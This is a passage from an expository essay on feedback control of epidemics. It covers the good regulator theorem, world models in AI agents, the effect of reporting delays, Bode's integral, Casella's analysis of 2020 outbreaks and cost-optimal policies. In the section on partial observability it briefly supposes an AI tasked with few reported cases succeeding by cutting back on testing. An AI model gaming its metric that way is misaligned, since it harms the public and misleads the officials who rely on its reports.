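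In their set-up, the system is in state s with a known probability p(s). The regulator picks a response r, and the state and response determine the outcome. The probabilities p(r|s) of each response in each state completely describe a regulator, which is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible.

The proof starts with an optimal regulator that, in some state, sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome a and sometimes one that leads to outcome b. In that state, it could instead always produce whichever of the two outcomes is more common overall. That would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which is impossible if the regulator was already optimal. So in each state, all of an optimal regulator's responses lead to the same outcome. If it uses several responses in a state, it can keep just one of them without changing the entropy.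 Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule, which assigns exactly one response to each state, a model of the system.

The rule that secured outcome a against the first three disturbances in Ashby's table would qualify, although it is only a list of instructions. Someone with only the list could not work out why disturbance 2 calls for response 3, or what would happen if the factory that supplied response 3 closed.

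The proof therefore establishes much less than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some regulators are just as successful without being models in their sense, though they call these unnecessarily complex. A mayor who tosses a coin to choose between two equally effective measures would be such a regulator. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that the rule could also assign the same response to every state, so a controller that ignored the system would count as modelling it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), the researcher John Wentworth points out that the proof assumes the regulator sees the system's state directly, so the regulator has nothing to reconstruct. A device that copied the state to its output would also count as a model.

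### What a thermostat can do without

An ordinary thermostat measures only the room's temperature. In the discussion of Harwood (2024), *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Richard Kennaway argues that the theorem does not cover thermostats or any other controller that senses the variable it controls. The theorem's diagram runs one way, from the state of the system through the regulator to the outcome, whereas a thermostat takes its information from the outcome. Harwood replies that one can draw the feedback loop as a chain of separate moments. Kennaway answers that even in this chain, no arrow runs from the weather to the thermostat.

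Conant and Ashby anticipated this case and claimed that their theorem covered it, but they considered it a primitive form of regulation. Their example is a cow, whose brain raises heat production when its blood cools. That mechanism alone would respond only after the blood had cooled, but nerves in the skin detect cold air earlier, so the cow can start warming itself before its blood temperature falls.

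A thermostat can work without the detailed knowledge of weather, walls and residents that a fixed heating schedule would need, whoever is right about the theorem's scope. Kennaway adds that it would work just as well with a boiler twice as powerful. For precise work, engineers use PID controllers, which respond to the size of the error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Kennaway found no sign of a model in the manual for one such controller.

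Building these controllers still takes some knowledge. Someone has to wire the thermostat so that cold turns the heating on, and someone has to choose how strongly a PID controller reacts to each of its three quantities, often by sending test signals and watching what happens. Another participant in the discussion adds that PID controllers perform poorly in some applications. Gershenson and Heylighen, who defend steering without knowledge of causes, require the controller to react before the problem has had time to grow. This is easy when heating a room, but in an epidemic the controller must act early because nobody can undo an infection.

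### When an agent must have a world model

Wentworth's repair of the theorem describes a situation in which a controller must model the system. The controller receives two batches of data and decides only after the second. Until then, it stores as little information from the first batch as it can without making worse decisions. The second batch also determines which decision it will face. Wentworth proves that if the range of possible decisions is wide enough, the stored information must be equivalent to the full probability distribution over states of the system, given the first batch.

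An AI that advises a health ministry is in roughly this position. Suppose that in January the reports imply either a 60 or a 70 per cent chance that a new variant is spreading, and that in March the ministry will ask a question nobody can yet predict. If the only possible question is whether to order tests, which is justified above 50 per cent, the AI can store either figure as "likely". If the ministry might also ask whether to close the schools, which is justified only above 65 per cent, the AI has to record which figure it was. With enough possible questions, every difference in probability matters to at least one of them, so the AI has to store much more than it would for a single known question.

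Richens and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, reach a similar conclusion about agents that can pursue many goals. By a world model they mean an approximation of the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Their agents pursue sequences of up to n sub-goals, and achieve each sequence with a probability at most a fraction δ below the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can put goals to such an agent and watch its choices can recover each probability p with an error of at most

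√(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method uses either-or goals. Suppose a questioner wants to learn how often closing schools for a week brings cases down. The questioner could let the agent choose between starting with action A and then seeing cases fall in at most k of the next 20 closures, or starting with action B and then seeing them fall in more than k. A competent agent starts with the action that goes with the likelier result. By varying k and noting where the agent switches, the questioner learns roughly how many of the 20 closures should bring cases down, and so the probability that any one closure will. The agent's choices contain this information whether or not its designers built in a model.

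If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.10 for sequences of 50 sub-goals and 0.03 for sequences of 500. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If p is 0.01, the error for 50 sub-goals can be as large as 0.02, twice the probability itself, so an agent could manage ordinary weeks very well without having learned how often a dangerous variant appears. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have a world model. Their experiments used a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences, even though every agent failed completely at some goals.

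Epidemics break some of the theorem's assumptions. It requires that every state be reachable from every other, but the simulated city can never regain susceptible residents. It also requires fixed probabilities, which new variants and changing habits would alter, and an agent that sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the requirement that the agent see the whole state. It also extends the result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. The extension holds when the goals concern the actual state of the world. If they concern only what the agent observes, Cifuentes notes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. An AI whose goal is few infections would therefore have to learn how infections respond to its actions, but one whose goal is few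 reported cases might not, since it could succeed by cutting back on testing.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, take a different approach, in which the model depends partly on how an observer interprets the controller. They count a controller as a good regulator if, from some starting point, it keeps the combined system of controller and world within an acceptable range indefinitely, for example by holding a room between 19 and 25°C. An observer can then treat each internal state of the controller as a belief that the world is in one of the conditions from which regulation will keep succeeding. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always change consistently as new measurements come in, so every good regulator can be interpreted as having a model.

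That saves the slogan, but the model may be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, and under the theorem it counts as having one unchanging belief, that the door is in a condition where it will stay open. By contrast, a detective who is ruling out suspects has beliefs that change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should always begin by building a model. Their theorem is less informative for assessing an AI than that of Richens and colleagues, because it also applies to a doorstop.

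### How people misread the systems they steer

Human controllers have models of the systems they run, and experiments show that these models are often wrong in the same ways. *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) used a game in which four players run a beer supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they fill the orders they receive and place their own, which take several weeks to arrive. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1. Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that, and nothing else changes. Only the retailer sees these orders.

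The teams' costs averaged about ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule. As stocks ran out, players ordered more, and they kept ordering because the beer had not come. When it all arrived, they stopped ordering almost entirely. Sterman traced the swings mainly to players' failure to allow for beer they had already ordered. Many players blamed the customers, believing that demand had gone up and down. A mayor who tightens restrictions again because the first tightening has not yet shown up in the case reports makes the same mistake as the players.

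In *The Logic of Failure* (1996), the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner describes one of his experiments, in which 48 participants each served for ten simulated years as mayor of a small town called Lohhausen, with almost unlimited power. Some left the town prosperous and others ruined it. Good and bad mayors proposed about as many explanations of what was happening, but the good ones tested theirs, while the bad ones tended to treat them as established. In another of Dörner's simulations, participants managed a fictional region of Africa called Tanaland. Many improved its medical care and food supply but overlooked the effect on population, which then outgrew the food, causing a famine.

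People also fail at tasks much simpler than these simulations, so the number of variables they have to track may not be the only reason they fail. *Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems* describes a study by Linda Booth Sweeney and Sterman, who showed graduate students at MIT the rates at which water flowed into and out of a bathtub and asked them to sketch the amount of water in it. Only 36 per cent did so correctly. Sterman later gave MIT students a graph of the numbers of people entering and leaving a department store each minute. Of these students, 94 per cent could read off when most people entered and when most left, but only 42 per cent could say when the store was fullest and emptiest. The store is fullest when the two lines cross and departures begin to exceed arrivals.

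Hospitals fill up in the same way. If 100 patients arrive each day and 60 leave, the hospital will still gain 20 patients a day after admissions fall to 80. An official who takes falling admissions as a sign that the wards are emptying will relax too early.

In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) tested whether the task itself caused people's errors. They presented the department store problem in line graphs, bar charts, tables and text, and performance remained poor. They concluded that difficulty with graphs, unfamiliar settings and lack of motivation could not explain the errors, and that people reason wrongly about accumulation itself. *Stock-flow failure can be explained by task format* argues instead that the way researchers pose the problem conceals what people understand. If so, better displays might fix part of the problem.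 Either way, a computer can do the arithmetic, and even an AI that only tracked occupied beds and infections whose effects have not yet appeared would spare officials some of these errors.

### How far ahead anyone can forecast an epidemic

A controller may understand an epidemic well and still be unable to forecast its peak. In *The turning point and end of an expanding epidemic cannot be precisely forecast*, Mario Castro and colleagues (2020) added lockdown to a standard epidemic model and fitted it to Spain's data from the first wave of Covid-19. The fitted model was compatible with very different futures. They could not tell from a slowdown in new infections when the peak would come, or whether the lockdown was strong enough to produce one. Predictions were reliable for a short period, but then the possible paths spread apart very quickly. The same thing happened with artificial data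 that contained no errors, so better reporting would not have solved the problem.

The simulated city shows why the peak is so hard to predict. Suppose that restrictions have brought R close to 1, but the mayor can't tell whether it is 0.95 or 1.05, and that there are 100 new cases a day. Two weeks later there will be about 95 or 105, a difference that chance could easily produce. After 20 weeks, leaving aside immunity, there will be about 60 or 164. The peak has already passed if R is 0.95, but cases are still rising with no sign of a peak if it is 1.05. People may also respond to the forecast and make it wrong.

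Brouwer and colleagues fitted a model to four weeks of data from Michigan's autumn 2020 wave and projected 6,600 reported cases a day two weeks later, with a 95 per cent range from 4,100 to 12,000. They think projections beyond two weeks are generally unreliable while an epidemic is growing exponentially. They consider epidemic models poor at forecasting but good at comparing scenarios, such as what would happen if transmission fell by a quarter.

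AI has improved the short-range forecasts. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes a system that writes forecasting programs, tests them and keeps improving the best. The system produced 14 models that predicted US Covid-19 hospital admissions more accurately than the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's ensemble, which combines forecasts from many research teams. The comparison used past data and covered forecasts a few weeks ahead, so it isn't evidence against the limit that Castro and colleagues found.

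More accurate forecasts need not lead to better decisions. Rao, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of infectious disease modelling in informing decisions for outbreak response*, looked for studies of whether models had helped governments during outbreaks. They found 33 relevant articles, none of which assessed the benefit objectively. In 31, modellers were reflecting on their own work.

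### How much understanding control needs

How much a controller has to understand depends on the task. The table sets out what several tasks in a pandemic response require.

| Task | What the controller must measure | What it must understand |
|---|---|---|
| Keep infections from growing | The trend in reports, with a steady share reported | Which way restrictions push, and roughly how strongly and how soon |
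| Keep hospitals within capacity | Admissions, discharges and occupied beds | How many infected people will need a bed in the coming weeks |
| Decide how far to lift restrictions | The share of people who are immune | How immunity and contact between people affect R |
| Choose among measures that nobody has tried | Infections by place and group | How each measure would work, which takes a world model |
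| Announce the date of the peak | More than anyone can measure | No model is good enough while R is close to 1 |

A controller that works like a thermostat suits the first task and, with some bookkeeping, the second. An AI could do both without a theory of why people catch the disease, if it acted early and somebody checked that the reported share stayed stable. Lifting restrictions or trying new measures takes the controller beyond its experience. Feedback will show that a choice was wrong only after people have caught the disease, so a model that predicts the result beforehand is very useful.

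A mayor who decides every week can use next week's report to correct this week's error, so forecasting the peak matters less for steering. It matters more for commitments that take longer than the forecasts reach. A city that needs six weeks to build a field hospital has to decide before it can know whether the beds will be needed, and a model can at best give it a range of scenarios to prepare for.

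## How delay limits feedback

In an epidemic, errors grow over time, so a mayor who waits until next week to correct this week's error will have a larger one to correct. How much it grows depends on the loop delay, the time between a change in the system and the effect of the controller's response. For the mayor, this delay includes the lag in case reports, the time taken to decide, and the time new rules take to change behaviour.

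### Why late corrections overshoot

In city A, infections grow at 0.10 a day, so any excess over the planned 1,000 infectious people doubles every seven days. Suppose the quarantine programme adjusts its isolations once a week, and each adjustment lowers the excess at the end of the week by 1.5 times the excess in the latest count. If the count is up to date, an excess of 10 would grow to 20 without the adjustment, but the adjustment lowers it by 15, leaving 5. If the count is a week old, the same rule makes the number of infectious people swing above and below 1,000 by growing amounts.

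| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess, up-to-date counts | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess, week-old counts | 10 | 12.5 | 10 | 1.3 | −12.5 | −27 | −35 | −30 | −7 | 31 | 72 |

At first the programme does too little, because it is responding to the excess of 5 from the week before the table begins. By week 3 the excess has almost gone, but the latest count available is week 2's excess of 10, so the programme removes another 15 and pushes the city below its plan. It also eases off too late, and the next peak is higher than the first.

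A gentler or stronger response would not help. If the programme cuts infections by less than the excess it has counted, the excess keeps growing. If it cuts them by exactly the counted excess, infections rise by another 5 every week, and if it cuts them by more, the swings grow. With up-to-date counts, cutting infections by anything between one and three times the excess would have worked.

### Bode's integral

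The American engineer Hendrik Bode showed in the 1940s that a feedback loop which damps some disturbances has to amplify others. Engineers break disturbances down into waves, which may be as fast as the weekly dip in laboratory reports or as slow as the seasons. The sensitivity, S, is the size of the wave that remains under feedback divided by the size of the one the disturbance adds. Feedback halves a wave if |S| is 0.5 and doubles it if |S| is 2. *Bode Integral Limitation For Irrational Systems* (Ariaei, Jonckheere and Chang, 2022) defines the sensitivity as S = 1/(1 + L), where L describes how one trip round the loop changes the wave.

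For a loop that contains a delay, the version of Bode's result in Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, reduces to

∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π Σ Re(p_k).

The left side adds up the logarithm of the sensitivity over all frequencies ω, counting damped waves as negative and amplified ones as positive. The right side contains the growth rates p_k of everything in the loop that grows by itself. If nothing grows by itself, the right side is zero, and the damped and amplified areas must be equal. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing the sensitivity curve down in one place makes it rise in another. For an epidemic with growth rate r, the right side is πr, so the total amplification must exceed the total damping by that amount.

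Suppose the mayor of the simulated city lets the epidemic spread with R at 2, so that r is 0.061 a day, and wants to halve every wave longer than 100 days. If reports and rules are too slow to affect waves shorter than 20 days, feedback must amplify the waves in between by a factor of about 2.5 on average. The factor would be only 1.2 if infections did not grow by themselves. A longer delay increases the factor because it narrows the band of waves over which the controller can spread the amplification.

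Åström also shows that any linear controller with fixed settings amplifies disturbances at some frequency by at least e^(rτ), where r is the growth rate and τ is the delay. This is the same as 2^(delay/doubling time). A disturbance grows for the whole delay before any correction reaches it, so a delay of one doubling time at least doubles it.

Åström illustrates the trade-off with a person balancing a stick. Human nerves take about 0.07 seconds to respond, and a short stick falls faster than a long one. Åström's rule of thumb is to keep rτ below 0.33, so a person needs a stick at least half a metre long. A camera-based system with a delay of 0.02 seconds could balance one as short as four centimetres.

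Middleton and Miller (2007), in *On the Achievable Delay Margin Using LTI Control for Unstable Plants*, calculated how much delay a linear controller with fixed settings can tolerate before control fails altogether. If the controller must work for every delay from zero up to some maximum, that maximum can't exceed 2/r for a process with growth rate r, or about 2.9 doubling times. Controllers can come close to this limit, but Middleton and Miller warn that those that do may be too fragile for practical use.

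### Four outbreaks in 2020

*Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?* (Casella, 2020) applies this theory to the first wave of Covid-19. It adds to the SEIR model a group of people who are still ill but no longer infect others, for example because they are in hospital. The model treats the susceptible share as constant, since probably less than a tenth of the population had been infected even in the worst-hit countries of Western Europe. The authorities see new cases, active cases and total cases, all with the same measurement delay.

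Casella adjusted the model by hand to match each country's reports. In the model, transmission falls in two steps, and the second is the lockdown. In Italy and Britain, the first step represents milder restrictions. In China and France, growth slowed before a lockdown could have taken effect, perhaps because people had become more careful. Casella estimated the measurement delay mainly from the gap between the lockdown and the peak in new reported cases.

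| Country | R at the start | R after the first step | R under lockdown | Doubling time after the first step (days) | Measurement delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 12 |
| Italy | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.82 | 5.2 | 9 |
| France | 3.8 | 2.28 | 0.74 | 5.3 | 12 |
| UK | 3.6 | 2.34 | 0.97 | 5.8 | 10 |

Casella did not do a detailed error analysis, and the model overestimated the French peak in active cases by about 15 per cent. Errors of that size matter little here, because the delays are far over the limit.

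Casella asked whether a government could steer an epidemic along a planned path, as mitigation requires. The British government pursued mitigation until 16 March 2020. Small errors grow while R is above one, so a government can't rely on a plan made in advance and has to adjust its measures as reports come in. Casella assumed, very optimistically, that the government knows the disease's timing and the effect of every measure, and that nothing unexpected happens.

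Casella also required, as a safety margin, that feedback amplify no wave more than twofold. A controller that meets this standard stays stable even if its measures turn out twice as strong as expected. Governments needed some such margin in 2020 because the effect of lockdown was uncertain. Casella cites an estimate from 11 European countries that lockdown cut R by 50 per cent on average, with a 95 per cent range from 10 to 80 per cent.

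Using an analysis from Åström (2000), in *Limitations on Control System Performance*, Casella concluded that rτ must stay below 0.156. Since r is ln 2 divided by the doubling time, this means

loop delay / doubling time < 0.225.

Italy's outbreak was doubling every 5.2 days, so the feedback loop could have a delay of at most 1.2 days, but the reports alone were 9 days behind. Casella adds two to four days for choosing measures and putting them into effect. With delays like these, a government could steer robustly only while R was below about 1.1. Halving the total delay would raise that limit on R to about 1.2.

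The 0.225 figure depends on how much safety the designer wants. The next table compares it with the looser limits from control theory, both for Italy after its first restrictions and for the simulated city with R at 2.

| Standard | Longest delay, in doubling times | Italy | Simulated city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casella's condition for robust control | 0.225 | 1.2 days | 2.6 days |
| Åström's rule for balancing a stick | 0.48 | 2.5 days | 5.4 days |
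| Worst amplification of 2, with an ideal linear controller | 1 | 5.2 days | 11.4 days |
| Stability with no safety margin (Middleton and Miller) | 2.9 | 15 days | 33 days |

Italy's total delay of 11 to 13 days meets only the last standard. With that delay, even an ideal linear controller would have amplified some disturbances more than fourfold.

The simulated mayor also reacts too slowly, even though the simulation reports every case immediately. The mayor sees an average of the past week and then sets the rules for the next week. The data are 3.5 days old on average when the mayor decides, and the decision is another 3.5 days old on average while it applies. The total loop delay is about seven days, but Casella's condition allows only 2.6.

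### Why suppression can still work

Suppression depends much less on feedback, because the government already knows which way to act and only has to act strongly enough. In Casella's version, the government does nothing until reported active cases reach a threshold, then imposes a lockdown strong enough to bring R below one. As long as the lockdown stays in place and nothing else raises R, infections fall without further adjustment, however late the reports are.

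The delay affects how large the outbreak grows before it starts to shrink. In Casella's model of Italy, active cases peaked at eight times their level when the lockdown began, and in France they peaked at ten times. During the nine days before the lockdown affected Italy's reported numbers, cases kept doubling every 5.2 days, growing by a factor of about 3.3. Active cases then grew by a further factor of about 2.4, because people remained active cases for around a month and new cases still outnumbered recoveries.

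A government that wants to protect its hospitals has to allow for this factor when it sets the trigger for a lockdown. About 4 per cent of Italy's active cases needed intensive care, so a region with 400 intensive care beds can cope with 10,000 active cases. If cases will rise eightfold after the lockdown, the region has to act at 1,250 cases, when only 50 people would be in intensive care. Casella warns that politicians without training in mathematical modelling may be caught by surprise once it is too late.

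The lockdown also has to be strong enough. With Casella's figures, infections would halve about every 13 days in China and every 27 days in Italy. In Britain, where R settled at 0.97, they would take about 200 days to halve, and a slight loosening would have made the epidemic grow again.

### Holding infections steady

Casella's condition applies only while R is above one. A mayor who holds new infections at 300 a day keeps R at one, so a small excess neither grows nor shrinks until the mayor reacts. Middleton and Miller prove that when the growth rate is zero, as it is here, a linear controller can be designed to tolerate any delay. But it has to respond gently, so it corrects errors slowly. In City A, by contrast, the growth rate stays at 0.10 because the quarantine programme isolates a fixed number of people.

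A government that responds in full can still lose stability. Galante, Ravazzi and colleagues (2022), in *Planning interventions in a controlled pandemic*, consider one that estimates how many people would have caught the disease d days ago without restrictions. If the estimate is 900 and the target is 300, the government cuts transmission to a third today. Let η be the deviation of infections from the target, and 1/γ the average infectious period. For small deviations,

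dη/dt = −γη(t − d),

so today's correction answers the deviation of d days ago. Galante and colleagues prove that the deviations die out if d is less than π/(2γ), or about 1.57 infectious periods, and turn into growing swings if it is more. The theorem as printed has (π/2)γ, which is a slip, because the proof and a later corollary give π/(2γ).

In the model by Galante and colleagues, the longest tolerable fixed delay is 1.57 infectious periods, or 15.7 days in the simulated city, where the infectious period is 10 days. Including the city's four-day latent period, which the model leaves out, raises the limit to almost 20 days. Averaging the reports smooths out noise but adds delay. In the model, very heavy smoothing lowers the tolerable fixed delay to one infectious period.

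Governments can also base restrictions on the number of hospital patients, which is easier to measure than infections but changes later. In the same model, restrictions that depend on total hospital occupancy are always stable against small disturbances. Restrictions that depend on intensive care occupancy can produce growing swings if they tighten too steeply as the beds fill. Galante and colleagues suggest providing enough intensive care beds that governments can base restrictions on total hospital occupancy instead. Their calculation leaves out the time governments need to decide.

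Nonlinear policies might also escape Casella's condition. Casella acknowledges that no theorem extends the condition to every feedback policy, and calls the result a benchmark. Middleton and Miller cite earlier proofs that linear controllers whose settings vary over time can tolerate any delay. Neither point shows that a practical policy would do better. Whether reacting to case numbers is worthwhile at all, even without delay, is a separate question.

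### Gain and delay margins

An epidemic with R well below one would seem safe from delay, but Parag, in *How to measure the controllability of an infectious disease?*, argues that R alone does not establish this. Parag treats an epidemic as an amplifying loop and measures how far the loop is from instability in two ways:

- The gain margin is the factor by which infections could be scaled up before control is lost. A margin of 2 means that the epidemic stays under control unless something doubles infections. A margin of one half means that they must be halved to bring it under control.
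- The delay margin is how much later interventions could take effect before control is lost.

If an intervention acts at once and removes a fixed fraction of infections, the gain margin is 1/R, and no delay can destabilise an epidemic with R below one. But interventions also change the timing of infections. Isolation, for example, leaves mostly the infections that people pass on early, before they are isolated.

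In one of Parag's simulations, an intervention cuts infections to an eighth, lowering R from 4 to 0.5. The gain margin is 2, as expected from R. But the intervention also changes the intervals between infections, and for one disease the delay margin is only about 4.2 days. With a delay of 3.5 days, a steady supply of 100 imported infections produces large swings. Other epidemics with R below one have delay margins of 7 to 14 days, and become unstable if surveillance and response delays together exceed them.

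This is possible because R describes what happens to a steady flow of infections. An intervention can shrink a steady flow and still amplify waves of a particular length. If a delay makes each amplified wave coincide with the next, the waves grow even though R is 0.5.

Late reports also weaken measures that target known cases, because people go on infecting others until someone reports them. Parag simulated an epidemic with R at 2 and an intervention that would have brought R down to 0.5 if every report had been immediate. Once the average reporting delay reached four days, the epidemic was out of control. Even without delay, such measures fail if health workers find a smaller share of infections than 1 − 1/R, which is half when R is 2 and 80 per cent when R is 5.

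It is unknown how often real epidemics behave like this. The delay margins depend on how an intervention changes the timing of infections, and Parag says too little is known to write realistic formulas. Parlangeli, in *Treating Epidemics as Feedback Loops*, adds that the method leaves out chance and suits continuous measures such as quarantine better than sudden lockdowns. Parlangeli interviewed the mathematician Alfio Quarteroni, who called the work a core contribution but wanted to see it validated on a real epidemic. Until then, the figure of 7 to 14 days is a reason to check for delay even when R is below one, but a health ministry could not rely on it as a deadline.

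### Faster decisions and faster tests

An AI could remove most of the time spent on deciding. Suppose the loop delay is 13 days, including 3 days for the decision. By Casella's condition, the government can steer only epidemics that take at least 58 days to double. If an AI decided at once, the delay would fall to 10 days and the limit to 44 days. An unrestrained epidemic in the simulated city doubles every 11.4 days, which is far too fast to steer in either case.

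The mayor could first slow the epidemic with a permanent restriction, then use feedback for fine adjustments. While nearly everyone is susceptible, a doubling time of 58 days requires a restriction level of about 0.52, and 44 days requires about 0.48. Because the AI responds faster, the 44-day doubling time is enough, and the city could stay slightly more open.

Shortening the delay helps more if the mayor is holding infections steady. Under the rule that Galante and colleagues analyse, with the city's latent period included, a 13-day delay is within the stability limit, but the swings in infections after a disturbance take about 44 days to halve. With a 10-day delay, they take about 23 days.

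Faster testing could save more time than faster decisions. If the laboratories and clinics halved their 10 days to 5 and officials still took 3 days to decide, the loop delay would be 8 days and the limit about 36 days, which is better than an AI could achieve with the old tests. With both faster tests and an AI making the decisions, the limit would be 22 days. Casella notes that laboratories could return results within hours, but that results took a week or more because equipment was short. Faster laboratories also wouldn't shorten the time before people develop symptoms and decide to take a test. Reducing that time would require testing people who feel well.

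### Predicting the present

A controller can also compensate for old data by calculating what has happened since. The quarantine programme in city A had figures for last week's excess and its own last correction. It could have doubled last week's excess and subtracted the correction to get this week's excess exactly, and could then have cut the excess by half every week. But it could not have predicted a disturbance that had yet to appear in the counts. If 10 infected travellers arrive today, the programme will not have data on them for a week, by which time the 10 infections will have grown to 20.

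Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020), in *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, designed a controller of this kind for the United States. They fitted a simple epidemic model to data from March to August 2020 and found a measurement delay of 11 days. Over 11 days in mid-March, the number of infected people grew from a few thousand to more than 100,000. Their controller uses the model to project the 11-day-old figures to the present, then chooses the mildest restrictions that will keep infections under a limit. The closer infections are to the limit, the more slowly it lets them grow.

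In a simulation starting on 1 June 2020, the controller kept the number of infected people below 200,000 while gradually lifting all restrictions. The real country had a second wave that summer. However, the controller was given the exact delay and disease parameters, so its predictions were perfect.

Molnár and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how far infections can exceed the limit when predictions are wrong. With their settings and nearly everyone susceptible, an error that leaves restrictions one percentage point too weak raises the guaranteed maximum from 200,000 infections to about 240,000, and a five-point error raises it to 1.1 million.

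Prediction is least reliable when the epidemic changes. Suppose a new variant halves the simulated city's doubling time from 11.4 to 5.7 days. A controller with 13-day-old data and no knowledge of the variant would expect infections to have grown by a factor of 2.2 over those 13 days, when they had actually grown by a factor of 4.9. An AI might notice the faster growth sooner than officials would, but it would still have to wait for the same late reports.

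## When a fixed rule does better than reacting to case numbers

Even with perfect and immediate data, a government may do better to keep its measures at one constant level than to adjust them to case numbers. *Fundamental limits on taming infectious disease epidemics* (Pugliese Carratelli, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and finds that the constant level does better for a wide class of cost functions.

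They modelled epidemics in which every infection and recovery happens by chance, at a rate that depends on the number of people in each group and on the measures in force. Costs build up at the rate

c₁ + c₂iz(u) + c₃i,

where i is the number of people infected and u the strictness of the measures. The first term is a fixed cost, the second the cost of the measures, and the third the cost of illness. The function z(u) can take any form, but both the second and third terms grow in proportion to the number infected.

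Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues used dynamic programming to find the lowest-cost policy. The method starts with a guess at the total future cost from every possible state of the epidemic. For each state, it then picks the measure with the lowest sum of immediate and expected later costs, updates the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. The resulting policy is the best of all possible policies, including every one that reacts to infections.

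The best policy never became stricter as infections rose, and over most of the range it did not change. Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues proved that it never becomes stricter in a simple model where people can catch the disease again after recovering. The proof also holds when one event, such as a crowded party, can infect a random number of people. They also computed the best policies over a wide range of settings for the SEIR model and for the SIR model, which leaves out the latent period.

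### Why the number of infections can be irrelevant

Suppose that almost everyone in a city is still susceptible and that each infection costs $1,000 in illness. A mild isolation programme costs $500 per infected person and brings R down to 0.8, while a strict one costs $2,000 and brings it down to 0.5. One infected person leads on average to five infections under the mild programme, counting the first, and to two under the strict one. Illness and isolation together then cost 5 × $1,500 = $7,500 under the mild programme and 2 × $3,000 = $6,000 under the strict one. With 10,000 infected people, both totals are 10,000 times larger, so the strict programme is still cheaper and the city has no reason to switch between programmes as case numbers change.

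In a very large outbreak, infected people more often meet others who already have the disease, so preventing one more infection has less benefit. The measures still cost as much per infected person, so the best policy either stays the same or loosens. It also loosens as immunity builds up, usually around the herd immunity threshold, which is the share of immune people at which an epidemic starts to shrink without any measures (1 − 1/R₀). If measures are expensive compared with illness, it is best to loosen them earlier.

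Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues also calculated the cost of a common kind of reactive policy, which does nothing until infections pass a threshold and then imposes the strictest measure. With R₀ at 3.5, this policy could cost several times as much as the best one. With a very low threshold, it cost almost the same as the best one, because the measures were then in force nearly all the time.

### When measures burden the whole population

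The result depends on whether the cost falls on infected people or on everyone. Isolation and treatment cost more when more people are infected, but closing every business costs about the same whether a city has ten infected people or ten thousand. If a closure costs each of a million residents $10 a day, the total is $10 million a day. That is $100,000 per infected person when 100 people are infected, but only $1,000 when 10,000 are. A closure that is far too expensive in the first case may be worthwhile in the second, so it can make sense to tighten restrictions as infections rise.

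Pugliese Carratelli and colleagues add this cost as a term c₄Nu, where N is the population. In their simplest model and for large populations, they prove that tightening can pay only while the infected share is below

(√(1 + χ) − 1)/χ,

where χ = c₂/c₄ compares the cost of measures per infected person with the cost per resident. If the two are equal, the limit is 41 per cent of the population infected at once, which leaves room for feedback in almost any real epidemic. If measures cost 100 times as much per infected person as per resident, the limit is 9 per cent. In their computed examples for the SIR model with costly population-wide measures, the best policy tightened gradually when R₀ was moderate. When R₀ was higher, it included some restrictions even at very low infection levels.

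The mayor in the simulated city controls the level of business restrictions, which is a population-wide measure, so the argument for a constant level does not apply. The argument applies better to a programme that finds and isolates infected people. Even there, a government would still have to count cases, because it needs infection data to estimate R₀ and the effect of its measures, and it needs those estimates to work out which constant level is best.

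### Waiting for evidence in livestock outbreaks

At the start of an outbreak, a government often has to choose between doing everything at once and adding measures as the need becomes clear. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, describe what it can gain by waiting. Later data allow better forecasts and more precisely targeted measures, and the outbreak may die out without any intervention. But the disease may spread further in the meantime.

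Smith, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Potential benefits of adaptive control strategies are outweighed by costs...*, measured this trade-off for foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious livestock infection. They compared five control strategies in a model of cattle farms across the United States. All five banned cattle movements within affected states and culled herds on infected farms. They differed in their additional measures, such as vaccinating or culling herds on farms that had been in contact with an infected farm, or on all farms within a certain distance of one.

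Each strategy had a fixed and an adaptive version. The fixed version started every measure at the first report. The adaptive version started the movement ban at the first report and culling the next day, but started vaccination only after new reports had risen by about 10 per cent for three days. For each version, Smith and colleagues simulated 100 outbreaks starting in each county of the contiguous United States, a total of 304,900 simulations.

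For the smallest 97.5 per cent of outbreaks, the two versions and doing nothing all gave similar results. Most of these outbreaks never spread beyond the first farm or stayed very small, so there was little for either version to control.

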